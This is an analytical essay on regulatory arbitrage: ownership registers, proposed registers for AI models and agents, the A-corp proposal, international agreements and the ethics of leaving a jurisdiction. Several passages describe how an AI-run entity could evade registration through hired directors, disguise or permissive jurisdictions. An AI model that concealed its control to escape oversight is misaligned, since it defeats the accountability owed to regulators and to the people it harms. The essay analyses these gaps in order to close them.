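Britain has campaigned for ownership transparency since 2013, according to RUSI's *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era*, and it opened a public register in 2016. The EU required its members to set up registers in 2015, and a 2018 amendment opened them to the public. That year Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to find that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. In Luxembourg, more companies closed than opened in 2020, the year after its register began. Some owners may have closed companies to avoid disclosing their names,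 but the pandemic also began that year.

In November 2022 the CJEU struck down the 2018 amendment in a case against Luxembourg's register. It held that letting anyone look up owners' personal details seriously interfered with their privacy and went further than the fight against money laundering required. Police, tax authorities and banks kept their access. The Court accepted that journalists and anti-corruption groups also have a legitimate interest in the data, and a 2024 directive gives them a right to see it.

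Many countries have been slow to provide that access. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 the Commission sent formal notices to 18 member states, including Germany, France and Luxembourg, for missing deadlines or failing to report what they had done. They had until 25 November to reply.

The Court has also applied similar reasoning to ordinary shareholders. Latvia let anyone download the names, addresses and identity numbers of every shareholder in a public company. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) held in September that EU data protection law forbids such unconditional access. After a ruling by Latvia's constitutional court on 9 November, the country's register moved the data on individual shareholders to its non-public part, according to Latvijas Republikas Uzņēmumu reģistrs' *Informācija par akcionāriem*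 (2026).

These rulings protect people from fraud and harassment and do not restrict official investigations, but they make chance discoveries less likely. Officials usually look up a company only after something has gone wrong, while a journalist browsing an open register might notice that one hired director signs for 400 companies with no apparent owner.

### The American exemption

In 2018 LoPucki thought the United States would not soon require companies to disclose who controls them, and cited a forecast that gave an earlier bill a 1% chance of passing. Less than three years later, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act. From January 2024, most small companies had to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to report. The public could not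 access the database.

Lawsuits repeatedly interrupted the scheme. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, and a final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. FinCEN will also delete the data Americans already filed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Treasury says the change spares millions of law-abiding owners a burden without harming national security.

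Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. They argue that FinCEN has rewritten the law by exempting nearly every company Congress meant to cover, and that deleting the data would break federal record-keeping rules (Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*). The exemption argument is serious because Congress is unlikely to have meant its national database to be almost empty, even though the Act lets the Treasury exempt classes of companies.

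The Act itself remains in force, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*). A later government could therefore bring reporting back, though it would have to collect the deleted data again. For now, a memberless Delaware LLC does not have to report anything to FinCEN.

### How accurate the records are

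LoPucki tested Delaware's records with BA 230 Corporation, the company whose charter replaced its board with an LLC. A Delaware company's annual report is supposed to name at least one director. LoPucki filed the company's report for 2016 without naming any, and the state accepted the payment and kept the company in good standing. Delaware also requires each company to have a contact person, but that person doesn't need to know who owns the company.

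Agents who form companies are supposed to check their clients' identities. A team led by the political scientist J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 such agents in 181 countries. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier test, Sharman formed a Nevada corporation with a hired director and hired shareholders, then opened an online account for it at one of the five largest American banks. The bank asked only for a scan of a driving licence, which showed an old address. Both experiments are more than a decade old, and many countries have since tightened their rules. The results are still strong evidence because the researchers tested what agents did rather than what the law required.

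Nobody checked the entries in Britain's register of beneficial owners, and in 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found that it listed about 4,000 owners under the age of two. More than 300,000 companies declared that they had no beneficial owner. Some of those declarations were surely correct, since a company with many small shareholders may have none. But an AI-run entity that made the same declaration would hardly stand out.

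The identity checks that Britain introduced in November 2025 cover beneficial owners as well as directors, so they should remove the infants and invented names from the company register. Existing directors had a year to comply. People usually prove who they are by matching their face to a passport, so a real person may pass without having any control over the company.

### Registering models and agents

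In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes registers for the AI systems themselves. One would cover the most advanced models, whose developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they used, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Hadfield first suggested this register in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, because governments otherwise know little beyond what AI companies choose to tell them.

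Businesses that buy access to a model would face penalties if they did not check its registration, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. The government would then not have to police every sale, and foreign developers would have to register if they wanted business customers. Suspending a model's registration would force these businesses to stop using it.

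Officials could use this register to find out what kind of system runs a company, but not who put it there. Hadfield's second register, for autonomous agents, comes closer. Every agent would have a public, lasting identity. If the law held users or developers responsible for what agents do, the register would link each agent to a person or business that could be served with a lawsuit, much as companies already name someone to accept legal papers. If the law one day let agents own property and be sued themselves, the register would also record their assets. Officials could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law, and businesses would then have to refuse to deal with it.

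### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that naming a responsible human is necessary but not enough. The paper uses "thin" identity to mean linking each AI action to a human, and "thick" identity to mean dividing AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that caused the harm.

They illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna deters nobody. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. AI systems are harder to sort because one system may start 17 copies of itself, hire models from other companies and shut them all down within minutes, and an outsider cannot tell which of them shared a goal.

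Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity for AI systems to run, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". It would work like this:

1. A human owner registers the A-corp. The owner's name goes on record, and a change of owner takes effect only once the register shows it.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a private cryptographic key. The register publishes the matching public key, which lets others check the manager's signature but not forge it.
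3. The manager issues limited tokens to other AI systems. One might allow purchases up to $100, and another only the reading of files.
4. A bank or supplier checks each signature against the register, and a transaction outside the token's limits fails.
5. Whatever carries a valid signature is legally the A-corp's act. The A-corp cannot plead that one of its AI systems exceeded its authority.

An injured person could sue the A-corp and take its assets. The owner would normally lose no more than what they had invested, but courts could hold the owner liable for more if, for example, the owner had ordered the wrongdoing or left the A-corp without enough money.

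The proposal leaves managers to work out which AI systems share a goal, because they would have reason to do so. An AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. A manager that gave full powers to a system with different goals could lose both. Suppose one copy of a model is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. The first might let the second arrange the taxi to the airport, but would not let it spend the whole budget. Managers would also avoid breaking the law, because paying damages would leave them less to work with. A-corps that chose their helpers badly would run out of money and disappear.

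This is an economic argument, and the paper offers no experiment to support it. It is persuasive for an AI system that expects to trade for years and has a lot to lose, but much weaker for one that could achieve its goal with a single harmful act, since a court can confiscate assets only afterwards. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps which profit from trade would help to stop a dangerous one, but this assumes the other A-corps would notice in time. Bankruptcy is also a costly way to weed out bad managers if the people they harmed go unpaid.

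Thin identity can be evaded by hiring someone to be an A-corp's owner in name only, which is as easy as hiring someone to be a company's director in name only today. In the EU, a public register of every owner's name would probably also conflict with the 2022 ruling, though a register open only to authorities and people with a legitimate interest might not.

Arbel and colleagues do not expect AI users to adopt the form widely on a voluntary basis. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer prefers customers who cannot be traced. They therefore want the law to require AI agents that take significant actions to be registered, and to require businesses to check the registration. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused.

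### Is one permissive jurisdiction enough?

LoPucki argues that rules for detecting software-controlled companies cannot work until nearly every jurisdiction adopts them. Until then, such a company can register in the most permissive jurisdiction and operate everywhere else.

The objection is strongest against beneficial ownership registers, because a company's place of formation usually decides what it must disclose. Even the United States now exempts its own companies from reporting their owners. A country can partly answer the objection by demanding the same information from foreign companies that want to operate or own assets there, as Britain has done since 2022 for those that own land. A year later, researchers from the London School of Economics and Warwick found that the new register still did not publish the real owners of about 70% of the properties, often because a trust or another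 company stood between the owner and the property.

Model registration does not depend on where the company using the model was formed. A developer that wants business customers in a large market has to register there, even if a small country does not require registration. Registration is weakest for models with published weights, which a company can run without the developer. Hadfield leaves open whether such a company should have to check registration, partly because open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 at the time. The best ones have since overtaken GPT-4, so a register that left them out would miss the models an AI-run entity would most want to use.

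For A-corps, Arbel and colleagues answer LoPucki directly. They argue that a large country can impose its requirements at points an AI-run entity has to pass, such as access to American markets and to computing power. How well this works depends on who does the refusing:

- **Banks** are the most promising. They already have to identify their corporate customers, and a bank that ignores the rules can lose its licence. Sharman's Nevada account is a reminder that they do not always look closely.
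- **Courts** can refuse to hear claims from an unregistered entity, as American states already do with outside companies that should have registered there. The entity could then not enforce its contracts. This would hurt a lender, which has to collect debts, far more than a shop that takes payment in advance.
- **Customers** are the least reliable. A business can check a register automatically, but few people will do so before buying a cheap subscription. Hadfield would put the duty only on commercial buyers.

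A permissive country could still cause trouble by issuing A-corp registrations to anyone who paid. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's A-corps only if they meet minimum standards, so a careless registry's certificates would have little effect abroad. Countries with large markets would have to keep checking that the standards were met and be willing to reject a friendly country's registry.

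Disguise is harder to deal with than a permissive registry. Arbel and colleagues would not place new duties on humans who act for themselves, so an AI-run entity could avoid registration by having a hired director sign its contracts and presenting itself as an ordinary company. A bank that checked the company's papers and the director's passport would find both genuine. Banks and registries could close part of this gap by asking every company whether an AI system makes its main decisions and which human can overrule it. A false answer would be fraud, which is evasion rather than arbitrage, and the director who signed it could go to prison.

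## International agreements that have limited arbitrage

A country that tightens its rules alone can lose business to one that does not. Governments have sometimes avoided this by acting together. Five of their agreements are old enough or large enough to show what such cooperation can do.

### Banking after BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company and one of its main banks in Luxembourg, another main bank in the Cayman Islands, and most of its management in London. Luxembourg did not supervise the group because BCCI did no banking there. The Caymans did not regulate the banks they licensed. The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank that the other two should supervise. *The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate's 1992 report on BCCI, adds that the group used separate auditors for Luxembourg and the Caymans, so no auditor saw the whole group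 either.

The missing supervisor was one problem, and the Bank of England's delay in acting against BCCI was another. Auditors told the Bank of England in early 1990 that they had found fraud, but it tried to keep BCCI open. It let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi and tentatively agreed to split it into three banks in three jurisdictions. The Bank of England changed course in late June 1991, when the auditors could not say how extensive the fraud was and a Manhattan prosecutor was close to indicting BCCI. Regulators closed BCCI on 5 July. About one million small depositors lost their deposits, according to *BCCI's Relationship with Foreign Governments, Central Banks, and International Organizations*, though liquidators later recovered most of what BCCI owed.

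The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from rich countries, responded a year later with the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992):

1. A home authority supervises the whole group, using consolidated accounts, and can block structures that get in the way.
2. A bank needs consent from both its home country and the host country before it opens abroad.
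3. The home authority can collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. If a host country finds any of this missing, it can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The last standard makes the others effective, because a bank with a lax home supervisor may be unable to enter the markets it wants. A host country may still admit such a bank, but only if it takes on the supervision itself.

Nobody can count the frauds that these standards prevented. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued at once that the standards left gaps banks could use. Four years later the Basel Committee (1996) published 29 recommendations for removing obstacles to cross-border bank supervision. There is better evidence about shell banks, which have a licence but no physical presence anywhere. They have little to offer if they cannot handle dollars. After the United States barred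 its banks from holding accounts for them, thousands of shell banks virtually disappeared, according to a US Senate report republished by Business Today.

The Basel Committee also limited competition over capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Banks can lend more cheaply if they hold less of it, so a lenient country gives its banks an advantage. The 1988 Basel accord set a minimum:

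capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

The 1988 Basel Accord counted ordinary company loans in full and home mortgages at half their value, so a bank needed $8 million in capital for $100 million in company loans but $4 million for the same amount in mortgages. Patricia Jackson and colleagues found in 1999 that the average ratio of capital to assets weighted this way at large banks in the main member countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, but they could not say how much of the rise the accord had caused.

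Banks soon found a way to exploit the formula. A loan to a safe company required as much capital as a loan to a risky one, so banks had a reason to sell the safe loans and keep the risky ones. The committee made the rules more detailed in 2004 and stricter after the 2008 crisis. The rules still have legal force only through each country's law, and they apply to banks, so an online lender that takes no deposits would usually fall outside them.

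### The money-laundering lists

Criminals can launder money through whichever country checks bank customers least. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for customer checks and beneficial ownership, evaluates countries, and publishes two lists. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses, and the black list names those that have not cooperated. On 30 October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the black list.

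Grey-listing does not prohibit any transaction. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks and investors do the enforcing. They treat a listing as a warning and may restrict credit to the country, which gives its government a reason to change the law.

The effect of listing on investment is hard to test, because the weaknesses that put a country on the list may scare investors away anyway. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, looked for a break in inflows at the moment of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of quarterly GDP. Over the surrounding quarters, inflows fell by between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP, mostly in emerging and developing economies. Only 40% to 70% of the fall reversed after a country left the list, probably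 because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

An earlier IMF paper, Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), found a much larger fall of 7.6%. That figure is also a share of quarterly GDP, as The Shift News' *Malta’s foreign capital inflow could drop by €250m if greylisted* makes clear. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* omits "quarterly", which makes the loss look four times as large.

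*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (2021) reported results that cast doubt on whether blacklists work through market pressure, though Case-Ruchala and Nance described the paper as work in progress. Lagarda and Verastegui's 2026 study deals better with timing and is the stronger evidence that listing costs a country money. But as they point out, it does not measure money laundering. A government could pass the laws needed to leave the list without catching more criminals.

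The lists also put the most pressure on countries that depend on foreign banks. The United States has not been listed, even though it has exempted its own companies from reporting their owners to the government.

### Automatic exchange of bank information

Tax authorities once had to ask a foreign government about a particular taxpayer, so they had to suspect that person first. The United States began to change this with a 2010 law, FATCA, which required foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. More than 100 other countries and territories then adopted a similar system, the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which began operating in 2017. Under the CRS, a bank works out where each foreign customer is resident for tax and reports the account to its own tax authority, which sends the details to the customer's country every year.

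In 2024 governments automatically exchanged information on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). Requests about particular taxpayers covered at least 32,000 people and companies.

The best-known estimate of the effect comes from the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris. Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues (2023), in *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, conclude that offshore tax evasion fell by a factor of about three in less than ten years, or by about two thirds. Before the change, owners failed to declare roughly 90% of offshore household wealth. For 2022 the report gives three scenarios:

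| Scenario | Wealth that banks fail to report | Share of it untaxed | Share of reported wealth untaxed | Untaxed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| Central | 30% | 90% | 0% | 27% |
| High | 30% | 100% | 10% | 37% |

In the central scenario, 30% × 90% gives 27%. All three scenarios use the 30% figure, which comes from Denmark. Researchers there identified people who had transferred money to or from their own foreign accounts in two consecutive years, and so must have had an account in between. In about 30% of cases, the Danish authorities had received no report.

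The Danish evidence is strong. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, found that automatic exchange had closed about 70% of the country's offshore tax gap, mostly because people brought money home. But Denmark has an unusually capable tax authority, and the researchers warn in the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* that their findings may not extend to other countries. If banks worldwide failed to report 50% of offshore wealth instead of 30%, then under the central method 45% would be untaxed, and evasion would have fallen by half rather than two thirds.

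Some evidence suggests that coverage is worse elsewhere. Moura and Økland estimate coverage at between 38% and 93% for the countries with the most detailed data, a range too wide to settle the question. Collin studied leaked records from an Isle of Man bank and found that the bank did not have to review or report 81% of the wealth that clients from participating countries held there. That duty passed to smaller firms with weaker reasons to comply. A large fall in evasion is well established, but the worldwide figure of two thirds is much less certain.

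Total offshore wealth hardly changed as a share of world GDP. In *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023*, Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025) infer that tax evasion cannot be the main reason people hold money offshore today.

The largest gap is the United States, which does not take part in the CRS and sends other countries much less information than it receives. American banks do not have to identify the people behind company accounts for these exchanges. Godar and Vergara (2026) calculate in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* that information exchange could cover 76% of Latin Americans' offshore wealth, but only 44% if money in the United States stays hidden. Many poorer countries receive no information because they lack the staff or data protection rules to join.

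The CRS also does not cover real estate, and countries will start exchanging data on crypto-assets only in 2027. Parrinello's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* explains that banks must report the owners of a passive company, which mainly holds investments, but not those of an active business. Banks would therefore usually report an AI-run entity with real customers only under its own name.

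### The 15% minimum tax

In 2021 more than 140 countries and territories agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. The rules apply to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% in some country, it owes a top-up:

top-up tax = (15% − rate paid) × (profit − allowance for staff and equipment)

The software group described earlier booked $80 million of profit in a haven and paid 5% there. If its subsidiary has hardly any staff or equipment, the top-up is 10% of $80 million, or $8 million. If the group instead has $200 million in wages and $200 million in buildings and machines there, the top-up is smaller. The allowance will eventually be 5% of each, which exempts $20 million of profit and reduces the top-up to $6 million. A haven can therefore still offer a rate below 15% to companies that move real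 work there.

The haven has the first right to collect the top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. A haven that stays out of the agreement therefore loses revenue without saving the group any tax, so even a government that dislikes the minimum tax has a reason to charge it.

In January 2026 governments weakened this mechanism for American groups. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* explains that under the agreement a haven can still charge these groups a top-up tax, but neither the parent's country nor any other country can. The official reason is that American law already taxes multinationals' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). But that law averages a group's foreign income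 and taxes across countries, so high tax in Germany can offset low tax in a haven.

The exemption also followed a threat from Congress, which had considered a "revenge tax" on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. Congress dropped the idea before the G7 countries announced the deal in June 2025. Debevoise & Plimpton's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) adds that governments will review the arrangement by 2029. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but only the United States qualified at the start, as RSM notes.

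The revenue evidence still consists mainly of forecasts. Alstadsæter and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a 15% tax without exceptions would raise about 9% of the world's corporate tax revenue. The exceptions governments had agreed by then cut the estimate to 4.8%. The 2026 exemption could lower it further, since the estimate assumed that American groups would escape the tax only on their domestic profits. Actual figures are arriving slowly because, according to Grant Thornton, the first returns, for 2024, were due from June 2026. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, claims in its *Annual Report* that the exemption has cost each country billions, but also says that the first official costings are only starting to appear.

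Governments are negotiating a separate UN tax convention and plan to agree its final text in mid-2027 (Tax Justice Network, *The State of Tax Justice 2026*). The United States is not taking part. Very few AI-run companies will have the €750 million in revenue at which the minimum tax applies, so neither the tax nor its exceptions matter to a small one.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. All countries benefit from the ozone layer, whether or not they help protect it. A country that stayed out could have kept using cheap CFCs and attracted factories from countries that had joined.

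The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to remove the advantage of staying outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. From 1993, they also had to ban imports from non-members of refrigerators, air conditioners and other listed products containing CFCs. A country that had not joined could be exempted from these restrictions if it proved that it met the treaty's limits.

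Suppose a country's factories save $10 million a year by using CFCs, but earn $30 million a year from selling refrigerators to members of the Montreal Protocol. If staying out meant losing those sales, the factories would be $20 million a year worse off. The loss grows as more countries join, which increases the pressure on the rest. South Korea, for example, at first expanded its CFC production, but joined after realising it could lose access to Western markets, according to Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996).

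Trade limits were one of several reasons for success. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and received money from a fund that richer members financed. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they found affordable substitutes sooner than many people expected. Brack's example suggests the trade limits changed some decisions, but it cannot show how many countries would have joined without them.

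Every UN member had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls, and according to the 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. Some producers cheated, but scientists could detect it because the gas they released shows up in air samples. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

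### Why some agreements worked better

| Agreement | Large market behind it | Cost of staying out | Shared information | Common minimum | Best evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel standards | United States, Europe, Japan | Hosts can refuse a bank | Consolidated accounts | 8% capital | Higher capital ratios, cause uncertain |
| FATF lists | Through international banks | Less foreign money | Published evaluations | A long list of standards | Lower inflows; effect on laundering unknown |
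| Bank data exchange | United States at first, then most rich countries | Mainly FATCA's 30% charge | Account data every year | Reporting duties, but no tax rate | Large fall in evasion |
| Minimum tax | EU, Britain, Japan | Other countries collect the tax | A return from each group | 15% | Mostly forecasts |
| Montreal Protocol | United States, Europe | Trade bans | Production and trade figures | Partial cuts, later a phase-out | About 99% phased out |

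A low common minimum seems to matter least. It makes an agreement easier to sign, and the Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50% cut in CFCs. But the exchange of bank data reduced evasion without setting a minimum tax rate, and a rate of only 15% did not keep the United States in the minimum tax.

Governments had to share information automatically to limit tax evasion through hidden bank accounts. Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found in 2014 that earlier treaties, which provided information only on request, mostly led evaders to move deposits to havens that had signed fewer treaties. Shared information is also useless if the authority that receives it doesn't act on it, as happened with the bank BCCI, whose depositors lost money.

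The best-supported explanation for why these agreements worked is that members controlled a market outsiders needed and made access depend on following the rules. Shipping fits this explanation, since port state control made access to ports conditional, while the failed 1986 convention on ship registration did not penalize countries that ignored it. However, the five agreements are a biased sample because all of them achieved something. They also cannot separate the effect of market size from that of the penalty, because the penalty's strength depends on the size of the market.

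A serious drawback of market power is that a country with a very large market can use it to exempt itself from international agreements, as the United States has done with sharing bank data and the global minimum tax. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because the American government wanted the treaty and the country's largest CFC producer came to support it.

### Agreements on AI

International agreements on AI have few of these features so far. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention requires governments to make their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government chooses how to address the risks from private companies, and national security is exempt. The convention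 needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

A series of summits has produced voluntary commitments. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a level that each company sets for itself. The United States and Britain, which both have major AI industries, declined to sign the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI that can share evidence but cannot make rules.

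Proposals to slow frontier AI development go further. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to build superhuman AI, drafted a full treaty in 2025. It would limit the computing power members could use to train models and require them to monitor large groups of advanced chips.

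| | Large market | Cost of staying out | Shared information | Common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Signatories have one, but do not use it | None | Reports to other members | Broad principles |
| Summit commitments | Most leading developers | None | Published safety frameworks | None; companies set their own |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not specified | Not specified | Tools could make checks possible | Not specified |
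| Draft treaty | Control of chip supply | Restricted access to chips | Monitoring of chips and training | A strict limit on training |

The draft treaty most resembles the Montreal Protocol, an approach that suits chips because few companies can make the best ones. But it would require a much greater sacrifice than the protocol did. Refrigerator makers could switch to another chemical and keep selling refrigerators, whereas AI companies would have to give up the more powerful models they are competing to build. A treaty could also do little about chips that countries already own.

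Limits on frontier training would not affect a small AI-run lender or pension adviser that uses an older model. The 1992 banking standards would suit such a company better. Countries could admit an AI-run financial firm only if a home authority had the power and the information to examine its whole business, or if the host country was willing to examine the business itself.

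## Whether lawful exit from a jurisdiction can be wrong

Even with these agreements, companies have many lawful ways to change which rules apply to them. A lawful exit ends a legal system's authority over a company through steps that the system permits. The law permits some things that are wrong, such as breaking a promise to a friend, so a lawful exit could be wrong too. Political philosophers have mostly asked why people must obey the state they live in, but their answers also bear on leaving it.

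### Three ways to leave

Suppose a reasonably just democracy has 1,000 companies. Each company registered there must pay $10,000 a year into a fund that compensates customers when a company fails. The fund covers all customers in the country, even those of foreign companies. People therefore buy more readily from small firms, which is worth $25,000 a year to each company. A company that sells automated pension advice wants to stop paying, and it could leave in three ways:

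- **Full departure.** The company pays its debts, closes its offices, stops selling in the country and starts again abroad.
- **Letterbox departure.** It registers abroad but keeps its staff, offices and customers where they are. Only its company law changes.
- **Dispersion.** It keeps its customers but puts its registration, AI model and servers in three other countries, so no authority can examine the whole business.

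The main moral theories test these exits in different ways:

| Test | Full departure | Letterbox departure | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it violate anyone's rights? | No | No, if the company pays its debts | Yes, if injured people cannot get compensation |
| Does it break an agreement? | No | Not if the home country permits it | Not if each country permits its part |
| Does it take benefits that others pay for? | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
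| Does it evade or undermine just institutions? | No | Only if it avoids duties the home country still imposes | Yes |
| Would it defeat itself if everyone did it? | No | Only if it relies on others staying | Yes |
| Does it leave people at the company's mercy? | No | Only if it removes a check on the owners | Yes |
| Does it wrongly weaken a country's control over its taxes? | No | Only if profits move on paper too | Yes, unless each country taxes its share |

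### Rights and the freedom to leave

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers the simplest defence of exit. Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person, even to bring about a better overall result. In his view, people own themselves and whatever they have justly acquired, and nobody may force them to support a project they never agreed to, so a state has no right to stop them from leaving. In his utopia, people form many kinds of communities and can leave any of them. Próspera's defenders also invoke this freedom.

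On this view, a full departure violates nobody's rights, and neither does a letterbox departure by a company that pays its debts. Nozick asks why a country that lets people emigrate to escape a compulsory scheme for the needy should not also let them stay and opt out, which is very similar to what a letterbox company does. Dispersion is harder to defend, because Nozick also holds that people who violate others' rights owe them compensation. A company should not arrange its affairs so that injured customers cannot find out what happened or collect anything.

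One objection is that the argument assumes the company owns its $10,000 free of any claim by the fund, even though company law created both the company and the fund. Nozick would reply that property rights do not come from the state. That reply has some force for a person's wages, but it is weak for a company whose owners are not liable to the people it injures, because the owners could not have created that protection by a contract among themselves.

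### Consent and residence

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison after being condemned to death. He imagines the Laws of Athens arguing that any adult who dislikes them may take his property and leave, so a citizen who stays has agreed to obey. They add that Socrates could have proposed exile at his trial, but escaping after the verdict would break the agreement. By this reasoning, the company may make any of the three exits if it leaves before a claim arises or settles the claim first.

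The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* notes that Socrates also says he owes Athens his birth and education. A company built with public research grants might similarly owe something even after leaving completely. But a government can write repayment into the terms of a grant, and if it does not, the debt is hard to measure.

John Locke took a stricter view of what counts as leaving. In the *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or just travels on its roads tacitly consents to obey its laws while they do so. Landowners who have given only this tacit consent can join another commonwealth once they give up the land. On this view, a company that left completely would have no further obligations. A letterbox company still uses the country's roads and courts, so it must still obey the laws that apply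 to businesses there. A dispersed company must obey the laws of every country it uses.

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), Simmons objects that using a road is not consent, because consent is a deliberate act. Silence can count as consent only if people know they face a choice, have a set time to object and a reasonable way to do so, and would not suffer badly for objecting. Emigration as a way of objecting fails the last condition for most people, because they cannot take home, family and friends with them. Simmons quotes David Hume's comparison of such people to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by leaping into the ocean.

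This objection is much stronger for people than for companies. Founders deliberately choose where to register, sign the papers and can often change the registration later for a modest cost, so registration is much better evidence of consent than residence. But the founders also accept the country's rules on leaving. If those rules let a company convert into a foreign one, a company that moves only its registration abroad breaks no agreement, and anyone who thinks the move is wrong needs a reason other than consent.

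### Fair play

H.L.A. Hart proposed such a reason in 1955. He argued that when people limit their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. John Rawls set out the conditions more fully in 1964 and kept the principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The scheme must be just, benefit its members, depend on nearly everyone's cooperation, and require some sacrifice from each of them. It must also be possible to enjoy the benefits without contributing. Anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme has to do their share.

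The compensation fund fits this description. A company that stays gains $15,000 a year after paying its contribution. A letterbox company, or a dispersed company with customers in the country, keeps the full $25,000 benefit because others pay. A company that leaves entirely gives up the benefit along with the cost.

*Tax Competition and Global Background Justice* (Dietsch and Rixen 2014) illustrates this kind of free-riding with two health clubs. A member of the cheap club finds that her card also opens the turnstile at the expensive one and starts exercising there. The expensive club's members can fairly complain that they are paying for her. The same complaint applies to a company that uses one country's infrastructure and educated workers but reports its profits in another.

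Nozick objected that people cannot create a debt by handing out benefits. Suppose your neighbours run a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. You have sometimes enjoyed listening, but Nozick denies that you must give up a day to run it when your turn comes. Rawls's version of the principle of fairness partly avoids this objection because it applies only to people who have accepted the benefits, and you can hardly avoid hearing a loudspeaker. A company can stop selling in a country, so its decision to stay is a much clearer case of acceptance.

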